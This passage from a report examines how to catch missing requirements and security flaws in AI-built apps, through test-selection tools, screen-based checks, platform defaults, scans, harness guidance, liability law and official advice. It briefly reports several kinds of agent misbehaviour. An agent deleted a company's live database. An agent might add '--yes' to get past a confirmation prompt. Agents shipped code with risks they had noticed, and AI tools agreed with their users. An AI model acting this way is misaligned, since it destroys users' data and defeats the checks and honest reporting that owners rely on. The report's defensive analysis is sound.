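These measures depend on somebody knowing which outputs are wrong. Both specifications would also accept 3, 2, and only the user can say whether the order matters. For the clinic, the specification "a client who books a free slot sees it in the calendar" is sound but very incomplete, because it also accepts an app that double-books the slot or shows the booking to strangers. A completeness test would reveal this only if its wrong outputs included one of those failures.

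### TiCoder

TiCoder, a system from Microsoft Research, helps users choose tests without writing them. Lahiri demonstrates it with the request "Find the shared elements from two lists". That wording leaves open whether a number that occurs twice in both lists should appear twice in the result.

1. The model writes several candidate programs and several possible tests.
2. The system runs every program on every test.
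3. It picks a test on which the programs disagree and asks the user whether the expected result is right.
4. It removes the programs that conflict with the answer.
5. It repeats this for a few rounds, then delivers the remaining programs in ranked order, along with the tests the user approved.

The system scores each test by dividing the number of programs in the smaller group by the number in the larger one. For example, if three of five programs keep repeated numbers and two drop them, a test that separates the two groups scores 2/3.

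| Proposed test | Programs that pass | Programs that fail | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4 give 2, 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 give 2, 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |

All five programs pass the test in the top row, so asking the user about it can't help choose between them. In Lahiri's example, the user says the other test's result is wrong, which removes the three programs that keep repeated numbers.

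*LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of the system with 15 programmers, about half of them doctoral students. Each did three short Python tasks. In each task, they were given five programs and had to say which, if any, was correct. Four were faulty programs written by a model, and the other was a correct one from the benchmark that supplied the task.

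| What the participant did first | Correct judgments |
|---|---|
| Nothing, and saw all five programs | 40% |
| Said whether proposed tests were right or wrong | 84% |
| Supplied the expected result of each test | 64% |

The rise from 40% to 84% was statistically significant, but the rise to 64% was not. Judging the tests also lowered participants' reported mental effort. Part of the improvement came from having fewer programs to compare, because correct answers to the tests removed one or two faulty ones. This still helps users, but it doesn't mean that people became twice as good at reading code.

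One task was to find the smallest number missing from a list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone who saw a test with 0 as the result correctly approved it. When participants had to supply the result themselves, half of them wrote 3. Recognising a right answer was evidently easier than producing one, which fits Boehm's "I'll know it when I see it". But Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have approved 3 if the system had proposed it.

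Such a mistake is very damaging because the system then removes every correct program, so the researchers consider it essential that users can skip a test. They also ran larger simulations that used the reference solution to answer every question correctly. Accuracy rose by about 46 percentage points within five rounds, but real users would make some mistakes and gain less.

The clinic owner could judge a test about Ana and Ben nearly as well as a programmer. But TiCoder, like ClarifyGPT, misses an omission that all its candidate programs share. If every candidate booked the slot twice, TiCoder would not propose the test.

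### Checks based on the screen

Another system is designed for people who can't read code at all. Vir, Chilton and colleagues (2026), in *FlowCheck*, let users state what should happen by selecting buttons, displays and saved data in the app itself. The system then checks the code without running it. A rule that the "Book" button must always update the calendar would look like this:

P(w(calendar) | A(book)) = 1

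Here A(book) is the click, w(calendar) is a change to the calendar, and the 1 means the change must follow the click on every possible path through the code. A 0 would mean it must never follow. Users can build such rules by clicking, and the system can show them on the app's page.

In one of the researchers' examples, a shop displays "Discount applied!" after a customer enters a code, but the total doesn't change. A user would notice this by looking at the total. A discount that disappears when the page reloads is harder to notice, and a rule can cover that too.

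Vir and colleagues put 30 faults into four AI-built apps, and the system found all 30 with no false alarms. When three models looked for bugs in the same code, the best one found 26. A written rule also still applies when the app changes. In the researchers' preliminary study, agents often dropped an earlier restriction when they added a new feature.

The system could fully express and check rules for only 11 of the 23 naturally occurring faults found in the preliminary study. It can't detect faults that depend on timing, such as Ana and Ben's double booking. Its rules also start from what happens in the app's interface, so they are poorly suited to cases where a stranger sends a request straight to the database.

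### Proofs against an incomplete specification

A proof is stronger than any number of tests, but it shows only that a program meets its specification. For example, a program that always returns an empty list is useless, yet it provably satisfies the loose specification for shared numbers.

The same can happen at the clinic. A proof that no sequence of requests can give one slot to two clients shows that r₃ in the product formula is certainly 1, whereas tests could only show that this is likely. But the product is still 0 if strangers can read the bookings.

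The proof also doesn't cover bookings in the receptionist's paper diary. In the relation K, S ⊢ R, it shows only that the code satisfies S, and somebody still has to check that K is true and that R includes everything the clinic needs.

Proofs work best where people have already agreed on a detailed description. Lahiri reports that the system 3DGen produced provably correct programs for reading 20 standard network formats, such as the one browsers use to look up web addresses. 3DGen started from published technical standards that define a valid message. The clinic has only one sentence from the owner. An app that shows every client's bookings to anyone who asks could also be proved correct against that sentence.

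## Safe defaults and responsibility

A platform or harness can supply some requirements so that neither the owner nor the agent has to think of them. For example, almost no application should let strangers read its table of clients, so a hosting company can keep every new table closed until somebody deliberately opens it.

### Databases that start closed

Supabase originally made each new table reachable through its public interface by default, assuming a developer would check the table and turn on row-level security. Supabase (2026) says it changed this default because agents and scripts now create tables too, often without anyone reviewing them.

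Supabase tightened its defaults in steps. During 2025, it began turning on row-level security automatically for tables created through its dashboard, according to its January review (Supabase, 2026). Agents often create tables in other ways, and project owners had to turn on automatic protection for those tables separately. On 30 May 2026, Supabase introduced a default that keeps new tables off the public interface until somebody grants access. It covered only new projects at first, and Supabase scheduled it for new tables in existing projects from 30 October.

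A grant determines whether a type of visitor can reach a table, before any row-level rule applies. If the clinic's agent forgets the grant, the booking page shows an error and the owner notices immediately. Under the old default, the page still worked when the agent forgot a protection, so the owner saw no error.

The error message includes the command that would fix the problem, so that an agent can correct itself. In Supabase's example, that command grants visitors without a login permission to read the table. The company tells developers to add the grant, row-level security and the rules together, but the database accepts a grant by itself. An agent that ran only that command would expose every booking again.

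### Private projects and public apps

Every project on Lovable's free plan was once public, so other users could read its source code and the builder's conversation with the AI. Many users thought "public" meant only that their finished site was visible, according to Lovable's *Our response to the April 2026 incident* (2026). The company stopped Enterprise customers from creating public projects in May 2025 and made new projects on all plans private by default in November 2025. In April 2026, after the faulty February update had reopened older public projects, it made almost all of those private too.

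This default protects the code and the conversation, but not the finished app. According to Lovable's *Does project visibility affect who can visit my published app?*, anyone can visit a published app at its address unless the builder adds a login or restricts network access. A clinic owner who sees the word "private" beside a project could easily conclude that strangers can't open the app.

Replit makes apps published from a personal workspace public by default. Apps published from an organisation's workspace are private by default, and visitors must sign in through Replit before they see anything. These defaults suit a clinic's public booking page and an employee's internal dashboard, but if the employee builds the dashboard in a personal account, it will be public by default.

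### Test data, live data and backups

After an agent deleted SaaStr's live database, Replit separated test databases from live ones. Supabase made a related change to its command-line tool, which developers and agents use to manage databases. In the old version, some commands acted on a local copy and others on the hosted project, so a command with no stated target could reach live data. Releasebot's *Supabase Release Notes* (2026) reproduces the company's account of version 3, released on 2 November 2026. Database commands now act on the local copy unless the user adds "--remote". The tool also asks for confirmation before changing a hosted project, and the default answer is no.

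When nobody is there to answer the confirmation prompt, the command fails unless it includes "--yes". This prevents many accidents, but an agent that keeps trying until a command works can add "--yes" itself. Replit's agent has fewer opportunities to make this mistake because it has no permission to change the live database.

Automatic backups also need nothing from the owner until something goes wrong, but they cover only some losses. If an update erases the clinic's phone numbers and the receptionist notices ten days later, a backup system that keeps seven days of history no longer has the numbers. Even a loss discovered after three days is awkward to repair, because if the clinic takes 30 bookings a day, restoring the whole database would remove about 90 newer bookings unless somebody copied them across first.

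### Scans before publication

Replit introduced a security scan that runs before publication and can be switched off by users (*September 26, 2025*, 2025). Today Replit also automatically checks the outside software packages an app uses and has an agent that audits the app's code before publication. It can prepare repairs for flaws in those packages, but that setting is off by default, according to Replit's documentation.

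On 1 June 2026, Lovable began automatically scanning every app before publication, which takes 10 to 15 seconds (Lovable, 2026). A deeper scan reads all the app's code and takes two to four minutes, but somebody has to start or schedule it. Lovable's current documentation lists what each scan checks. For the clinic, that would mean roughly the following.

| Fault in the clinic's app | Automatic checks | Advanced checks |
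|---|---|---|
| The appointments table has no row-level rules | cover it | cover it |
| A row-level rule lets everyone read the appointments | cover it | cover it |
| The page's code contains a secret key | do not cover it | cover it |
| Any logged-in client can use a function meant for the owner | do not cover it | cover it |
| Two clients can book the same slot | not designed for it | not designed for it |

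The first two faults let strangers read everything while the "My bookings" page kept working. According to Palmer, Lovable's 2025 scan would have missed the second. Neither set of checks is designed to find double bookings, because both look for weaknesses an attacker could use.

Lovable recommends the deeper scan for apps that handle sensitive data or are about to launch publicly. The clinic's app meets both conditions, but the owner has to know that the automatic scan left something out.

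A scan also helps only if somebody acts on the result. When critical problems remain, Lovable shows them to the user, who can ask for repairs or publish anyway. Administrators can block publication until the problems are fixed, but only new Enterprise workspaces have this setting on by default. Professionals also release software with known flaws. SC Media UK's *Vibe Coding Risks Are Real* cites research by the security company Checkmarx in which 75% of firms admitted doing so sometimes or frequently. The clinic owner is even less able than a professional to judge what a warning means.

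### A harness with a security guide

A harness can supply security guidance as a standing instruction. Deng and colleagues tested this in their replay of 70 known vulnerabilities by adding engineer Addy Osmani's public security-hardening guide to the agent's harness, while keeping the model and the short requests the same. The flaw came back in 25.7% of runs (54 of 210) without the guide and 11.9% (25 of 210) with it.

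| Failure mode | Runs in each condition | Flaw returned without the guide | Flaw returned with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden security rules | 66 | 24.2% | 9.1% |
| Demo-oriented design | 42 | 31.0% | 11.9% |
| Incomplete change propagation | 30 | 13.3% | 3.3% |
| Function-fix side effects | 27 | 48.1% | 25.9% |
| Forgotten obligations | 21 | 28.6% | 28.6% |
| Insecure instructions | 12 | 8.3% | 0% |
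| User-dependent security | 12 | 8.3% | 0% |

The guide helped about as much as asking for production-ready code, but a platform can install it for every user, including those who wouldn't think to ask. The guide more than halved the flaws from hidden security rules, which are the closest match to a specification gap.

The guide made no difference to forgotten obligations, such as the password check that existed only as a reminder in the login page's code. That flaw recurred in six of 21 runs with or without the guide, although a modest effect could go undetected in so few runs. A general guide can remind an agent to check passwords, but it can't list the jobs left unfinished in a particular project. A simple program could find many of these by searching the code for reminders before publication. It would have to concentrate on areas such as logins and payments, since a reminder about a cosmetic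 change shouldn't delay a release.

Deng and colleagues recommend turning common unstated requirements into rules that a program checks at every stage of the work. They also want the harness to block a release when the agent has noticed a risk and left it unresolved. If blocking had led to a repair in all 90 runs where the agent did this, the overall rate at which flaws returned would have fallen from 25.8% to 20.5%. Blocking would not have prevented the other failures, because the agent never acknowledged the risk in those runs.

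### Rules that only the clinic can set

A platform can safely block strangers from reading a client's diagnosis by default, but whether the receptionist should see it depends on the clinic. A receptionist may need the diagnosis to book an appointment of the right length, but clients in a small town may want only their doctor to know it.

| Decision | Reasonable default | What the clinic may need instead |
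|---|---|---|
| Which bookings can a client see? | Their own | A parent also sees a child's |
| Who can read a diagnosis? | The treating doctor | The receptionist or a second doctor can read it too |
| How many clients can book one slot? | One | Eight, for a group exercise class |
| What happens to a client's records when they leave? | The app keeps them | The app deletes them after the period the law requires |

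The platform can still provide a way to enforce these decisions. Supabase notes that its database can hide individual columns from particular users, so the clinic could show the receptionist appointment times without diagnoses. But somebody has to specify which columns to hide and from whom.

Strict defaults make the owner more likely to face the decision. A receptionist who can't open a file will complain right away, while one who can read too much has no reason to mention it. The result is safe only if the agent responds to the complaint by granting access to just the column the receptionist needs. Even with the security guide, flaws from fixes that remove a protection altogether (function-fix side effects) came back in about a quarter of runs.

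### When a default gets in the way

Some information has to be public. Clients need to see the clinic's free times before they log in, and a closed appointments table prevents that. The agent could open the whole table, but publishing a separate list of only the free times, with no names, would be safer.

Changing a default can also break software that already works. After Supabase's command-line change, an automated release that omits "--remote" may update a temporary local copy and report success without updating the live app. Supabase took a gentler approach when it decided to turn off GraphQL, a second way of reaching its databases, by default. In January 2026, it announced that it would also turn GraphQL off in existing projects more than 30 days old, but only if they had never used it.

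Blocking publication is the most disruptive default when the scan is wrong. Suppose 1,000 owners each try to publish an app, and 100 of the apps have a serious flaw. A scan that catches 90% of the flawed apps and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones would block 135 owners, including 45 with sound apps. If only 10 apps had the flaw, the scan would block nine flawed apps and about 50 sound ones. Owners who see many false alarms will learn to override them, so blocking works best for faults that a program can identify with near certainty, such as a table with no row-level rules.

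Lovable tries to reduce repeated warnings by recording which findings a user has dismissed and why. In the company's own tests, this cut ignored findings by about 20%. But a user who dismisses a correct warning may not see it again.

### Who answers for an omitted requirement

Platforms place most of the responsibility on the user. Lovable tells users they remain responsible for their app's security, and Supabase describes application-level security as each customer's responsibility. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Managing security risks in vibe coding (ITSM.60.043)* (2026) similarly states that the tool writes the code but the user remains responsible for directing the work and validating the results. It also acknowledges that producing secure software still requires technical expertise, which the clinic owner doesn't have.

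The agent does most of the design and programming, while the person responsible for the result may have contributed only a few sentences. Deng and colleagues call this "responsibility misalignment". A clinic owner working alone also has no colleague to review the code, and can't tell whether the agent has made up for the missing review.

One reply is that only the owner knows what the app is for. A platform can't tell from a column called "notes" whether it holds diagnoses or recipes, and it doesn't know which staff the clinic trusts. If platforms were held responsible for every omission, they might refuse to host medical apps, or charge more for inspections than the clinic can afford. The owner also decides when to publish and benefits from the app.

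This is a good reason to leave the clinic's own rules to the owner, but a weak reason to hold the owner responsible for an open database, because that fault has nothing to do with the clinic's purpose. Security practitioners quoted by SC Media UK also divide the responsibility. Tracey Hannan-Jones, a consultant, says the problem lies with organisations that put code into use without adequate scrutiny. Fay Sears, who runs information security at the healthcare software company Semble, thinks vibe coding companies should supply consistent secure layers and prompt or warn their users.

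The model's developer knows least about the clinic but is the only party that can change how the model behaves in every product that uses it. Deng and colleagues suggest training models specifically to preserve security under pressure to finish a task, because the strongest model they tested was no safer than the middle one.

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that whoever could have prevented an accident most cheaply should often bear its cost. Applying this to the clinic would divide responsibility according to the kind of omission.

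| Omission | Who could have avoided it most cheaply |
|---|---|
| A new table is open to strangers | The platform, with one default for all its customers |
| The agent notices a missing password check and delivers the app anyway | The maker of the harness, by blocking the release, or the model's developer, through training |
| The receptionist can read diagnoses | The owner, if the agent asked |
| The owner publishes despite a warning that strangers can read the records | The owner, if the warning explained this in plain words |

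The last two rows depend on what the agent or platform told the owner. A warning that "RLS is disabled on public.appointments" would give this owner very little chance to avoid the leak.

### The law in December 2026

European law has separate rules for leaks, insecure products and injuries. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, the clinic is normally the controller of its clients' records, because it decides why and how to use them. The clinic must protect the records with appropriate security, no matter who wrote the software. A hosting company that processes the records on the clinic's behalf has its own security duties.

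The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of software products, among other things, to design them securely, assess their risks and provide security updates for at least five years, according to Lawfare, which adds that the United States has no general equivalent. Under the regulation as adopted in 2024, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026, but most of the other duties start on 11 December 2027.

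Under the Act, a manufacturer can be someone who has a product developed and markets it under their own name. A person who uses an AI agent to build a phone app and sells it could therefore be the manufacturer, even if they have never read the code. The clinic's booking page probably falls outside the Act, which generally excludes websites that don't support a product's functions.

The revised EU Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software as a product. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and injured people will not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. They can claim for injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, and the loss of data they don't use professionally.

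Most of the clinic's likely failures don't fit these categories well. The clinic uses its booking records professionally, so the directive doesn't cover their loss. A privacy breach alone doesn't create liability under the directive, though a client might have a claim under data protection law. The directive would be more relevant if a faulty app lost an urgent appointment and the delay injured the client.

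A platform's terms of service can divide costs between the platform and the clinic, but they don't normally bind the clinic's clients, who never agreed to them. The directive also bars a manufacturer from excluding its liability to an injured person by contract. A clause that makes the owner responsible for security therefore doesn't protect the platform from every claim.

### Official guidance

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wants toolmakers to do much of the work. In a speech on 24 March 2026, its chief executive, Richard Horne, said that coding tools must be designed and trained not to introduce or spread unintended vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA Conference*. On the same day, Dave Chismon, the agency's chief technology officer for architecture, wrote that AI-generated code currently poses intolerable risks for many organisations. He proposed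 six safeguards, including tools that write secure code by default, fixed rules that limit what the code can do, and hosting that contains the damage from bad code. The recommendations have no legal force, but if adopted, they would protect even software owners who had never heard of them.

In guidance dated 26 October 2026, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advises organisations to match their oversight to the risk. A prototype without sensitive data needs less review than software that handles personal information. The Centre also warns that AI tools tend to agree with their users, and recommends asking questions that don't suggest a preferred answer. The clinic owner would learn more by asking "What could a stranger read in this app?" than by asking "The app is secure now, isn't it?"

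Because the clinic's app holds medical information, it belongs at the stricter end of this scale. Lovable advises users with sensitive data to consider a review by a security professional. The owner could hire one to review only the access rules, and explain to them what the receptionist and each doctor need to see.
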